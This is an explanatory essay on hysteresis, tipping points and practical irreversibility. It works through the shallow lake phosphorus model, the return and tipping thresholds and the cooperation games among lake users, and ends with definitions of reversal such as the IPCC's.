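# Hysteresis and tipping points as models of practical irreversibility

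## What do hysteresis, tipping point and irreversible mean?

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its history as well as its present conditions. For instance, a shallow lake that has turned murky under a heavy load of phosphorus may stay murky after the load falls back to a level at which the water used to be clear. In everyday usage, a tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change sets off a large one. Ecologists, climate scientists, economists and political scientists use the two ideas to explain why some changes take far more effort to undo than to cause. They often call such changes irreversible, which can mean anything from "hard to undo" to "impossible to undo".

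*Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) traces the mathematics of tipping points to work of the 1880s, including Henri Poincaré's on bifurcations, the points at which a small change in conditions produces a different kind of behaviour in a system. The oldest uses of the phrase "tipping point" that van Nes, Arani and colleagues found for *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (2016) come from studies of racial segregation in American cities in the 1950s, where it meant the conditions that led white residents to leave a neighbourhood rapidly. The phrase became common in climate science and ecology only after Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* appeared in 2000.

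### State, lever and feedback

The state is the quantity that describes the system's condition, such as the phosphorus in a lake or the share of people who use a technology. The lever is an outside condition that drives the state and that people can change, such as the inflow of phosphorus or the price of the technology. Mathematicians call it a control parameter. The same quantity can be a state or a lever, depending on the question. Phosphorus in the water is a state in a study of how the lake stores it, but a lever in a study of how clear the water is.

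A feedback is a causal loop in which a change in a system's state leads to a further change in that state. Positive feedback amplifies the original change and negative feedback dampens it, whether the change is good or bad. In the lake, submerged plants keep the water clear, and murky water deprives the plants of light. Each of these effects is negative on its own, but van Nes and colleagues point out that together they form a positive loop, in which losing plants makes the water murkier and leaves even fewer plants. The same loop can also help the lake recover.

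Positive feedback does not always run away. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a synthesis published in 2026, express its strength as a loop gain *g*, where each trip around the loop multiplies the last change:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

With *g* = 0.5, an initial change of 1 unit causes further changes of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. With *g* = 1.2, the successive changes are 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on, growing until something else in the system stops them.

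### The ball and the valleys

*Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) uses a picture, now standard in the field, in which a system's state is the position of a ball in a hilly landscape. The ball rolls downhill and settles at the bottom of a valley, which represents a stable state. If the landscape has two valleys, the system has two alternative stable states, so it can settle in either one under the same outside conditions. The hilltop between the valleys is an unstable equilibrium, where the ball could balance but the slightest nudge would send it down one side or the other. A valley's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the ball rolls into it.

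*Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of the *Global Tipping Points Report*, explains tipping points with the example of a person tilting back on a chair. After a small tilt, the chair drops back upright. If the person tilts past the balance point, they fall to the floor, which is also a stable state.

Moving the lever reshapes the landscape under the ball. A valley can become narrower and shallower while the ball at its bottom hardly moves, so someone who watches only the state may notice little. Scheffer and colleagues use "resilience" for the size of the valley, meaning the largest disturbance the system can take without ending up in the other valley. They acknowledge that "stable state" is a simplification, since real ecosystems fluctuate all the time.

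### Three response curves

Suppose someone moves the lever very slowly and plots where the state settles at each position. Scheffer and colleagues distinguish three possible shapes for this curve. It may be smooth, so that the state changes roughly in step with the lever. It may be nearly flat over some range and then steep. Or it may fold back on itself, so that over a range of lever positions there are two stable states with an unstable one between them.

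A single equation can produce all three. Van Nes and colleagues illustrate tipping with a well-known model of overgrazing:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − c·x²/(x² + H²)

Here *x* is the amount of vegetation (the state) and *c* is the grazing pressure (the lever). *K* is the amount of vegetation the land would support without grazing, and *H*, set to 1, is the amount at which the herd eats at half its full rate. The first term is growth and the second is what the herd eats. A herd in dense vegetation eats its fill and takes only a small share of the plants. As the vegetation thins, that share rises, which thins the vegetation further.

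- **Smooth (*K* = 2).** Raising the grazing pressure from 1.45 to 1.55, or by 7%, lowers the vegetation from 0.66 to 0.62, also by about 7%.
- **Steep but reversible (*K* = 5).** The same increase in grazing cuts the vegetation by more than half, from 2.5 to about 1.2. Yet there is still only one equilibrium for each level of grazing, and a return to 1.45 brings the vegetation back to 2.5.
- **Folded (*K* = 10, the value in the original paper).** The vegetation declines gradually until the grazing pressure reaches 2.60, then collapses from 4.8 to 0.4. Reducing the pressure to 2.0 leaves it below 0.7. Only when the pressure drops below 1.79 does the vegetation recover, rising to 7.7.

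Only the folded curve gives hysteresis. When the lever reaches 2.60, the tipping threshold, the original state disappears and the system shifts to another. People must then bring the lever back to 1.79, the return threshold, before the system returns to its original state. The distance between the two thresholds, about 0.8 here, is the hysteresis gap. Ecologists call the collapse a regime shift, meaning a large, lasting change from one self-sustaining state to another.

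Inside the gap, the state of the vegetation depends on its history. At a grazing pressure of 2.1, the vegetation can settle at 7.1 or at 0.6, with the hilltop between them at 2.3. If the pressure rises to 2.5, the upper state falls by less than a fifth, to 5.8, but the hilltop rises to 3.7, so the loss of vegetation needed to tip the system shrinks from 4.8 to 2.2. Most of the damage at this stage is to resilience, which a survey of the plants would not detect.

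Even systems of the same kind can follow different curves. Shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis in response to nutrients, according to Scheffer and colleagues, while deeper lakes may respond smoothly. A similar equation for lakes can be used to calculate the two thresholds.

### What is easily mistaken for hysteresis

A slow recovery can look like hysteresis on a graph. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) analyses a simple system with no alternative states, in which the state moves towards its equilibrium at a speed of *m* times its distance from it. If the lever shifts the equilibrium at a steady rate *r*, the state trails behind by *r*/*m*. With *m* = 0.5 per year, the lag is 2 units when the equilibrium moves 1 unit per year and 0.2 units when it moves a tenth as fast. The state therefore traces one path as the lever rises and another as it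 falls, but the gap between the paths shrinks towards zero as the lever slows down, whereas hysteresis from a folded curve remains however slowly the lever moves. To tell the two apart, one can put the lever back where it was, hold it there and wait to see whether the state returns. For a forest or an ice sheet, the wait may be too long for this test to be practical.

A system can have a threshold without hysteresis if it crosses at the same point in both directions. Water can cool below 0 °C before it freezes, whereas ice melts at 0 °C, so the transition temperature depends on the direction of change. Other phase transitions, which physicists call second-order, occur at the same point in both directions. Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, collected 64 published examples of thresholds in ecosystems and the societies that depend on them.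 They classed 24 of the shifts as irreversible and 32 as reversible, and only eight of the reversible ones showed hysteresis. Walker and Meyers thought the collection too small for serious analysis, and some of its examples are conceptual models without data, but it doesn't support the assumption that thresholds normally involve hysteresis.

The speed of a change is also a poor guide to whether a system has passed a tipping point. Walker and Meyers note that lakes can turn murky suddenly, while in rangelands shrubs replace grass gradually even after the feedbacks have changed. Scheffer and colleagues add that neither a large shift nor a positive feedback proves that alternative stable states exist, since a system that responds steeply but reversibly can show both.

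Path dependence is a broader idea than hysteresis. In the loose sense, it means that past events constrain later ones, which is true of almost anything with a history. Lenton and colleagues treat hysteresis as one example of it. More exactly, a system shows hysteresis if two states are possible under the same external conditions and the system switches back under different conditions from those that caused the original switch. Showing that a country's past shaped its institutions is not enough to show hysteresis.

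### Three ways to tip

Ashwin and colleagues classify tipping by its cause. In bifurcation tipping, an external condition changes so much that the system's current stable state disappears. In noise-induced tipping, a random shock such as a fire or a severe winter pushes the system out of a stable state that still exists. In rate-induced tipping, the external condition changes too fast for the system to keep up with its moving equilibrium, although a slower change to the same level would not have caused tipping.

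The causes often combine, because when a lever shrinks the basin, a smaller shock is enough to tip the system. The cause also affects how the system can return to its earlier state. After a random shock, the lever may not have moved, in which case there is no earlier setting to restore. Someone has to push the state back over the hilltop or move the lever to the return threshold.

### Where the definitions disagree

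Abrams and colleagues propose three essential properties of a tipping point: self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. They prefer "persistence" to "irreversibility" because a return need not be impossible. The system must not return by itself when the pressure falls back to the level at which it tipped, but deliberate intervention may still bring it back. They judge that the spread of smartphones does not qualify because it had network feedbacks and some lock-in but no sharp threshold.

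Earlier definitions of a tipping point used different criteria. Milkoreit and colleagues examined 71 papers from across the sciences, found 23 features in the papers' definitions, and reduced the most frequent ones to four necessary conditions, including multiple stable states. Van Nes and colleagues would accept any case in which positive feedback drives accelerating change to a new state. Lenton and colleagues, several of whom later signed the stricter definition of 2026, expressly allow for reversible tipping points.

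| Definition | Self-reinforcing change? | Abrupt? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Nes and colleagues, 2016 | Yes | Accelerating | Not necessarily |
| Milkoreit and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hysteresis is enough |
| Lenton and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Often | Often |
| Abrams and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Sharp threshold, but possibly slow change | Yes |

Part of the disagreement is between disciplines. According to Abrams and colleagues, climate scientists have concentrated on thresholds and persistence, ecologists on feedbacks and alternative stable states, and social scientists on how behaviour spreads through networks. Social scientists have paid less systematic attention to thresholds and persistence because people can foresee a change and act on it. Milkoreit and colleagues also found that none of the social science papers in their review sample actively used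 the mathematics of bifurcations, and that it was often unclear whether the social systems had stable states at all. Social scientists may therefore call something a "social tipping point" without making any claim about a return threshold.

Some researchers doubt that one term should cover so much. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) observe in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on a human timescale. They also object that the word "point" implies a single critical value. In some climate models, the Atlantic overturning circulation (ocean currents that carry warm water northwards) collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical emissions.

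Abrams and colleagues respond to criticism of single threshold values by proposing a surface of thresholds that depend on several conditions. The Amazon forest might survive 50% deforestation under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, and collapse at 20% under another. Likewise, the grazing model's threshold of 2.60 holds only for *K* = 10. But a surface does not account for the ocean circulation case, because the outside conditions are the same in every run. That case looks more like noise-induced tipping, where one can give the odds of a collapse at a given setting of the lever but not an exact threshold.

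### Lock-in and irreversibility

Lock-in is a situation in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time. The term covers any cause, including hysteresis and people's unwillingness to make a change that could reverse the situation.

A change is practically irreversible when it could be undone, but nobody concerned has the means, time or cooperation to undo it. It is strictly irreversible when no amount of effort could undo it.

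## Why can undoing a change take more than causing it?

After a lake tips from clear to murky, its sediment releases far more phosphorus than before, adding to what still flows in from the surrounding farms and towns. To clear the water, people have to cut the inflow by enough to offset this extra supply. How the lake loses and recycles phosphorus determines how large the cut must be and whether any cut is large enough.

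### The lake equation

Ecologists and economists usually study the problem with one equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here *x* is the phosphorus in the water (the state) and *a* is the inflow from the surrounding land (the lever). The term *bx* is the phosphorus that sinks, flows out or ends up in other organisms, and *b* is the rate of loss. The last term is recycling from the sediment, which is small at first (0.01 at *x* = 0.1), climbs steeply to 0.5 at *x* = 1, and then levels off towards 1. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021), a survey of this literature, explains the S-shape by citing observations that sediment stores phosphorus up to a critical level, then releases it rapidly until the release saturates.

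Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, interprets the last term more broadly, as representing all the feedbacks in the lake, including the one between murky water and dying plants. Once the plants are gone, the tiny animals that eat algae lose their daytime shelter from fish, and the sediment, no longer held by roots, is stirred up more easily. The mathematics is the same under either interpretation.

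*The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) obtains the equation by rescaling one in physical units. At *x* = 1, recycling runs at half its maximum rate, and *a* = 0.1 is an inflow of a tenth of that maximum. *b* combines several properties of the lake, and it falls if the lake flushes out less phosphorus or if the sediment can release more.

With *b* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1, the lake has three equilibria, which are easy to check by hand:

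| Phosphorus *x* | Inflow | Recycling | Loss | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Stable (clear) |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Unstable (hilltop) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Stable (murky) |

The inflow makes up half of the phosphorus supply in the clear lake but only a sixth in the murky one, so the same cut in inflow removes a much smaller share of the supply after the lake has tipped.

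### Calculating the two thresholds

At equilibrium dx/dt is zero, so the equation can be rearranged to give the inflow that would hold the phosphorus at any chosen level:

a(x) = bx − x²/(1 + x²)

Where this curve slopes upwards, the equilibrium is stable. A little extra phosphorus would need a larger inflow to sustain it, and since the inflow has not changed, the extra phosphorus drains away. Where the curve slopes downwards, the equilibrium is unstable. The thresholds lie where the curve turns, so one finds them by setting its slope to zero:

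b − 2x/(1 + x²)² = 0

For *b* = 0.60, the solutions are *x* = 0.408 and *x* = 0.788. Putting these back into a(x) gives a tipping threshold of 0.102 and a return threshold of 0.090. The same steps for two lower rates of loss give very different results:

| Rate of loss *b* | Tipping threshold | Rise in phosphorus when the lake tips | Return threshold | Cut needed from the tipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
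| 0.60 | 0.102 | 0.41 to 1.02 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | 0.074 | 0.31 to 1.44 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.48 | 0.062 | 0.28 to 1.65 | −0.020 | More than 100% |

A return threshold of −0.020 means that people would have to remove phosphorus from the lake, which they cannot do by polluting less. If all inflow stopped, the phosphorus in this lake would fall from 1.65 to 1.33 and stay there, because at that level recycling adds phosphorus as fast as the lake loses it (both rates are 0.64).

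Even with this lake, there is some time to act after the inflow passes 0.062. With no inflow, the lake's hilltop is at *x* = 0.75, which Singh, Quinn and colleagues (2018), in *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, call the critical phosphorus threshold. The phosphorus has to climb from 0.28 to that level before the lake is trapped, and until then, stopping the inflow completely would still clear the water.

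The return threshold is much more sensitive to *b* than the tipping threshold is. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the tipping threshold falls by 0.04 and the return threshold by 0.11. This is because loss equals *b* times *x*, so lowering *b* reduces loss more when the lake holds more phosphorus, and it holds more just before it returns than just before it tips.

### Reversible, hysteretic and irreversible lakes

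Two threshold values of *b* separate lakes that behave differently. One extra unit of phosphorus in the water adds *b* to the loss and 2x/(1 + x²)² to the recycling. The extra recycling is greatest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where it equals 3√3/8 (about 0.65). If *b* is higher than that, extra phosphorus always adds more to the loss than to the recycling. a(x) then increases with x throughout, so each inflow has a single equilibrium and there is no hysteresis.

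The lower boundary comes from setting the inflow to zero. Apart from *x* = 0, an equilibrium then requires

b = x/(1 + x²)

The right-hand side is the recycling per unit of phosphorus in the water, and it peaks at 1/2, when *x* = 1. If *b* is above 1/2, loss exceeds recycling at every phosphorus level, so a lake with no phosphorus inflow eventually clears. If *b* is 1/2 or less, recycling alone can sustain the murky state.

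These ranges correspond to three classes of lake that Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) defined in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*. (Eutrophication is the over-enrichment of water with nutrients.)

- **Reversible (*b* above about 0.65):** recovery is immediate and proportional to the cut in inflow.
- **Hysteretic (*b* between 1/2 and about 0.65):** recovery requires extreme cuts for a period of time.
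- **Irreversible (*b* of 1/2 or less):** cutting the inflow alone cannot bring recovery.

The verbal definitions fit the equation only loosely. A lake with *b* = 0.68 is reversible, but its recovery is neither immediate nor proportional where its response curve is steepest. A small disturbance there takes about 22 times as long to fade as it would in water with almost no phosphorus. Hysteretic lakes don't always need extreme cuts in inflow either. At *b* = 0.64 the thresholds are 0.120 and 0.119, so a cut of 1% is enough, whereas close to *b* = 1/2 the inflow has to stop almost entirely. We therefore can't tell much about how hard a hysteretic system is to reverse without an estimate of the gap between its thresholds.

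"Irreversible" here means that reducing inflow alone cannot restore the lake, as Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock specify. Mäler and colleagues point out that changing *b*, for example by releasing a certain type of fish, could still restore it.

### When background conditions change

In the table of thresholds, reducing *b* by only 8%, from 0.52 to 0.48, lowers the tipping threshold by 16%. It also turns a lake that would recover after a 73% cut into one that no cut can restore. People could therefore tip a lake in the mistaken belief that a large enough cut would reverse the change.

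Warming could cause a change of this size. In a student thesis, *Temperature Consideration in the Shallow Lake Model and Its Policy Implications*, Zhao (2024) multiplies the recycling term by a factor that grows by about 6% per degree Celsius, an estimate based on experiments with sediment and water samples. Under this formula, a lake with *b* = 0.65 at 15 °C, just inside the reversible range, becomes hysteretic after half a degree of warming, and a lake with *b* = 0.52 becomes irreversible after about 0.7 °C. Zhao assumes that warming doesn't change the rate of loss, so these figures are illustrative and should not be read as forecasts.

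Zhao also finds that a lake with *b* = 0.68 at 15 °C would be prone to irreversible pollution at a summer temperature of 25 °C. This would follow if the lake stayed at 25 °C all year. But at 5 °C, the formula puts the same lake well inside the reversible range, so with seasonal cooling it might still recover over several years.

Pollution can also change the background conditions. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, simulated a lake whose users adjusted their pollution as they learned about the lake's condition. Phosphorus slowly accumulated in the sediment and moved the lake closer to its threshold, until a large pulse of inflow tipped it. In one version, an elected board of "environmentalists" and "individualists" set the pollution target. Changing the rules for elections and decisions altered how often pollution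 outbreaks occurred and how long they lasted, but did not prevent them.

### Why people pollute close to the threshold

Even people who know about the hysteresis may have good reason not to stay well below the tipping threshold, as Mäler and colleagues show. In their model, each community around a lake gains ln(aᵢ) from its own phosphorus emissions aᵢ, because farming is profitable, and loses cx² from the phosphorus x in the shared water. The weight *c* is how much the community values a clean lake. If *c* is 0.36 or less, the best policy is to accept a murky lake.

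With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, the best total inflow is about 0.100, only 2% below the tipping threshold of 0.102, and it keeps the phosphorus at 0.33. The calculation assumes perfect knowledge and no random shocks, and Mäler and colleagues warn that a small mistake could tip the lake and cause large losses. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock found that variable weather, policy delays and uncertain parameters usually lower the best inflow.

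If two communities decide separately, the model has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither community gains by changing only its own emissions. In one, the lake is clear, with a total inflow of 0.101. In the other, it is murky, with an inflow of 0.211 and phosphorus at 1.51, and both communities are much worse off.

Suppose the communities around the murky lake agree to cut their inflow to the ideal level of 0.100. The phosphorus falls from 1.51 to 1.0 and stops, still far above the target of 0.33. To reach the target, they have to cut the inflow below 0.090, wait for the lake to clear, and only then raise it back to 0.100. The extra cut is small, but an agreement that simply set the ideal inflow would fail, even though the lake would improve at first.

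A tax on emissions can replace the agreement, but the ideal tax would change continuously as the lake recovered. Mäler and colleagues therefore also examine a constant tax, which would be easier to administer. With two communities, the constant tax leads the lake to the desired state from either equilibrium, but with 100, a second stable outcome remains, with phosphorus at about 1.0, so a lake that starts out murky may stay murky.

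Impatience can have a similar effect even when a single planner controls the whole lake. If the planner discounts future benefits heavily enough, the model again has two stable outcomes, and which one is optimal depends on the initial amount of phosphorus. The planner would keep a fairly clean lake clear. A badly polluted lake could still be restored, but the planner would leave it murky because the benefits of clear water would come too late to justify the years of reduced farming.

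### Which results depend on the recycling curve

The hysteresis requires the S-shape of the recycling curve. *Network resilience* (2020) notes, for a general version of the equation, that without recycling the only equilibrium is *x* = *a*/*b*. The phosphorus then rises and falls in proportion to the inflow. If recycling rises steeply from the start and then flattens, there is also only one equilibrium for each inflow.

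The three classes appear in the same order for any smooth S-shaped recycling curve that starts flat at zero. Hysteresis begins when *b* falls below the curve's steepest slope. Irreversibility begins when *b* falls below the highest ratio of recycling to phosphorus, which is always lower than the steepest slope. Between these two values of *b*, the lake is hysteretic but recoverable.

The numerical boundaries, however, depend on the exponent 2 in x²/(1 + x²). Gromov and Upmann write the general form as x^q/(1 + x^q) and say that researchers usually choose *q* = 2 because it makes the mathematics tractable. They add that a larger exponent would not substantially alter the qualitative picture. That is true of the existence of the three classes, but a larger exponent can move a given lake from one class to another. With *b* = 0.60 throughout, the thresholds are:

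| Exponent *q* | Tipping threshold | Return threshold | Cut needed from the tipping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 84% |
| 8 | 0.366 | −0.111 | More than 100% |

A steeper curve makes this lake harder to tip and harder to restore, so a lake that has withstood heavy pollution for a long time won't necessarily recover easily. *Time scale of resilience loss*, a 2019 study of lake water quality, uses an exponent of 8, so that value is not far-fetched. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the equation's other parameters also vary considerably between lakes. The equation can explain how a 12% cut might be enough for one lake and no cut enough for another, but measurements from a particular lake are needed to tell which of them it resembles.

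The equation also treats the sediment's store of phosphorus as constant. According to *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025), the early economic literature, including the work of Mäler and colleagues, made this assumption. *Time scale of resilience loss* instead gives the sediment its own equation, in which phosphorus settles from the water, returns to it through recycling, or is permanently buried at a rate of 0.1% a year.

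The amount of phosphorus in the sediment changes so slowly that one can treat it as fixed for a few years at a time and work out the lake's class from that model's parameters. The lake is reversible below about 53 grams of phosphorus per square metre of sediment and hysteretic between 53 and 157 grams. Above 157 grams, once it turns murky, it stays murky even without inflow. Decades of pollution could therefore move a lake through all three classes while its water remained clear.

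Over a longer period, no lake in this model is irreversible. If the inflow of phosphorus stops, outflow and burial keep removing it, so the amount in the sediment must eventually decline. The process is slow because most of the phosphorus that the sediment releases sinks back into it. A murky lake with 200 grams of phosphorus per square metre in its sediment would take about 70 years to clear after all inflow of phosphorus stopped.

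## When is a change impossible to reverse, and when only very hard?

The change in the lake with a loss rate of *b* = 0.48 is irreversible only in the sense that cutting the inflow cannot undo it. Someone who can act on the lake in other ways may be able to clear it. Whether a change is irreversible therefore depends on what the people trying to reverse it control, how much they can spend and how soon they need the result.

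### How to rescue an "irreversible" lake

One way to clear the lake is to raise *b*, its rate of phosphorus loss, for example by flushing it with cleaner water. Once the inflow has stopped, raising *b* by about 4%, from 0.48 to just above 0.50, eliminates the murky state. Another way is to remove slightly more than 44% of the phosphorus at once, which lowers it from 1.33 to below the hilltop at 0.75. The lake then recovers by itself.

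People can also combine these measures, or remove more phosphorus to make up for a smaller cut in inflow:

| Inflow | Rate of loss *b* | Murky state | Hilltop | Removal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 44% |
| 0 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 33% |
| 0 | Above 0.50 | None | None | None |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.51 | 0.56 | 63% |

Neither measure has to be permanent. Once the lake has cleared, *b* can fall back to 0.48, and the surrounding communities can resume some pollution as long as it stays below the tipping threshold of 0.062. But an increase in *b* that is only just large enough clears the lake slowly. At *b* = 0.51, the phosphorus takes about seven times as long to fall below 0.75 as it does at *b* = 0.60, because loss barely exceeds recycling when *x* is close to 1.

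Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, concludes that, in general, irreversibility "depends on the manipulations one allows". Dredging, Meyer's example, removes phosphorus from the sediment and can restore a lake that no cut in inflow would clear. Dredging and flushing reshape the landscape under the ball, and people have to maintain the new shape until the ball has rolled far enough. Taking phosphorus out of the water pushes the ball itself, and a push that is slightly too weak has no lasting effect. If people remove 40% of the phosphorus instead of 44%, the phosphorus level climbs back to 1.33.

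### Irreversible for whom, and by when?

Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, treat irreversibility as a relation between a change and a particular party. They do so because every change is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, yet none is in the sense that someone with enough time, energy and resources could in principle undo its effects. If a farming community's fertile soil erodes, it makes no difference to the community that the soil could re-form on a geological timescale, or that a rich country could replace it.

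Pols and Romijn think that reversing a change can become harder in steps. At one step, individuals can no longer reverse it and their community has to act. At another, the community lacks the time or resources, but a government or an international organisation could still help. Reversal can also become harder even if the thing to be restored does not change any further. For example, a community that loses much of its money may no longer be able to afford repairs it could once have made.

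Whether a change can be reversed depends as much on the time available as on the money. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which either concept played a substantial part. About three quarters of the articles gave no definition. Some of the rest used "irreversible" for any change that persists after its cause returns to its earlier level, which would include a lake that recovers once the cause is cut by only a further 12%.

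Buhr and colleagues also quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its fifth assessment report, the IPCC called a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery took substantially longer than the change had taken. In its sixth, it instead compared the recovery time with the "time scale of interest". Suppose a lake turned murky after 60 years of pollution and would take 70 years to clear once the pollution stopped. The change is hardly irreversible by the older definition, since 70 years is not much longer than 60. By the newer one, it is irreversible for a mayor who plans ten years ahead, but not for someone concerned with the next five centuries.

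Both IPCC definitions count only recovery through natural processes. The change in the lake with *b* = 0.48 would therefore be irreversible under either, even if someone had the equipment to clear the lake within a year. The definitions make sense for forecasting what will happen without intervention, but people can't use them to judge whether intervention would work.

### When the return is costly or nobody holds the lever

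People call a change irreversible when reversing it would take too much money or effort, when nobody involved controls what would have to change, when the parties cannot cooperate to reverse it, or when there is no way to reverse it at all. Only the last kind is strictly irreversible.

The lake with *b* = 0.52 is an example of a costly return. Its communities could clear the water by cutting pollution to 73% below the tipping threshold, but they would have to give up much of their farming until it cleared. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that people can often restore developed land, and even lost forests, at considerable expense. Sunstein therefore suggests that the reversible and the irreversible may lie on a continuum, and that the useful question is how much a reversal would cost. A costly change becomes practically irreversible when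 reversing it would cost more than anyone is able and willing to pay.

With *b* = 0.48, communities that control only the inflow cannot clear the lake, however much farm income they sacrifice. Money helps them only if they can use it to buy another means, such as a dredger, or to pay someone who has one to use it. If they assume that deeper cuts to the inflow would eventually work, they may spend everything they have on them and still have a murky lake.

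Some changes are practically irreversible now because nobody has invented a way to reverse them. A new technology could alter that. It is hard to tell these changes in advance from strictly irreversible ones, since failing to think of a way back does not prove that there is none.

### When the parties cannot cooperate

A group may be able to reverse a change and gain from doing so, yet still fail to act. Wagener and de Zeeuw (2018), in *The Tipping Game*, a Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics discussion paper, call such a system physically reversible but socially irreversible. They apply the lake model with *b* = 0.60, where the thresholds are only 12% apart, to a lake with ten identical users. Each user has the gains and losses from the model of Mäler and colleagues and discounts the future at 3%.

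Some of the users may form a coalition that maximises its members' joint welfare, while the others act alone. The coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Members have a strong temptation to leave because, in this model, each member of a coalition of eight emits only an eighth as much as an outsider. But a member who leaves may cause the lake to tip, or prevent it from recovering.

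Wagener and de Zeeuw computed the outcome for different values of *c*, the weight that users give to clean water, for a lake that starts with no phosphorus and for one that starts murky, at *x* = 1.75:

| Weight on clean water *c* | Lake that starts clear | Lake that starts murky |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6.0 | Stays clear without cooperation | Clears without cooperation |
| 1.69 to 6.0 | Stays clear without cooperation | Clears if enough users cooperate |
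| 1.5 to 1.69 | Stays clear if enough users cooperate | Clears if enough users cooperate |
| 0.88 to 1.5 | Stays clear if enough users cooperate | Stays murky |
| Below 0.88 | Turns murky | Stays murky |

At *c* = 2, eight of the ten users must cooperate to clear the lake, but it then stays clear without any cooperation. At *c* = 1, a stable coalition can protect a clear lake, but none can restore a murky one. The physical obstacle is small, and all ten users would restore the lake if they cooperated, but their coalition would not last because each member would do better by leaving. The same users with the same preferences therefore end up with a clear or a murky lake depending on which they started with.

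Wagener and de Zeeuw attribute the asymmetry to the lake's distance from each threshold. In the clear state, the lake is close to the tipping threshold, so one careless user could tip it, and this danger gives everyone a reason to be careful. In the murky state, the lake is far from the return threshold, so no user can restore it alone. A large group has to make sacrifices together, and users who don't join also benefit.

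They also find that when cooperation cannot prevent tipping, the users lose little from the shift, because it is modest or because they care little about clean water. The same reassurance does not apply to restoration. In a simpler version of their model, cooperation to restore the system can also fail because the window for tipping back is very small, so a system that is almost physically irreversible may prove socially irreversible.

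The results depend on the institutions in the model. Users decide once, at the outset, whether to join, only one coalition can form, and nobody can pay others to join or punish them for leaving. A binding contract, a subsidy or an authority with the power to tax might make cooperation possible at *c* = 1. Social irreversibility is therefore also relative, since it means that these parties, under these rules, will not reverse the change even though they physically could.

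### When no way back exists

Buhr and colleagues distinguish relative irreversibility, which depends on a timescale or some other human concern, from categorical irreversibility, where no reversal is technically or even conceptually possible. Their main example of the latter is extinction, though they note that proponents of "de-extinction", the attempt to recreate lost species, claim that even extinction could be reversed. The obstacle may be a lack of technology when preserved tissue contains a species' DNA, but if no trace of the DNA survives, nobody can know what to rebuild.

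The loss of a species is then partly a loss of information, and lost information can be impossible to recover. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, uses the key only once, and destroys every trace of the key and the original message. The encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so no computer could work out which one was sent. A message locked with a forgotten password is still recoverable if someone could in principle find the password by trying every possibility, even if the password is so long that the search might outlast the Sun.

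Distance can also rule out a return. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, a signal sent from Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away. Nearer galaxies outside our cluster will eventually pass beyond reach too. If a spacecraft travelled to one of them and stayed too long, nobody on Earth could recall it.

### Absorbing and metastable states

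All of the rescues so far depend on someone intervening, but whether a system can escape by itself is a separate question. A system in an absorbing state cannot leave it through its own dynamics. An isolated animal population that has fallen to zero is in such a state, because no parents are left to produce young. A skill can come close to an absorbing state when nobody practises or teaches it any more.

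Random disturbances will eventually end a metastable state, though it may take an extremely long time. Water cooled below 0 °C can stay liquid until enough of its molecules happen to line up to start an ice crystal. After that it freezes quickly.

An absorbing state need not be strictly irreversible, because people may be able to act from outside the system:

| Situation | Can the system escape by itself? | Can people reverse it? |
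|---|---|---|
| Murky lake (*b* = 0.48, no inflow) with random disturbances | Yes, eventually | Yes, by raising *b* or removing phosphorus |
| Species extinct on one isolated island | No | Yes, by bringing animals from elsewhere |
| Species extinct everywhere, with no DNA preserved | No | No |

A formula associated with the physicist Hendrik Kramers, who published his work on the problem in 1940, estimates how long a metastable state lasts on average. The landscape has a height *V* at each point, and the ball moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Small random pushes of strength σ shake it. The barrier ΔV is the height of the hilltop above the bottom of the valley. The mean wait before the ball crosses the hilltop is then roughly

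T ≈ C × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

where *C* depends on how sharply the valley and the hilltop curve. The wait grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, and it is even more sensitive to the noise, because σ is squared.

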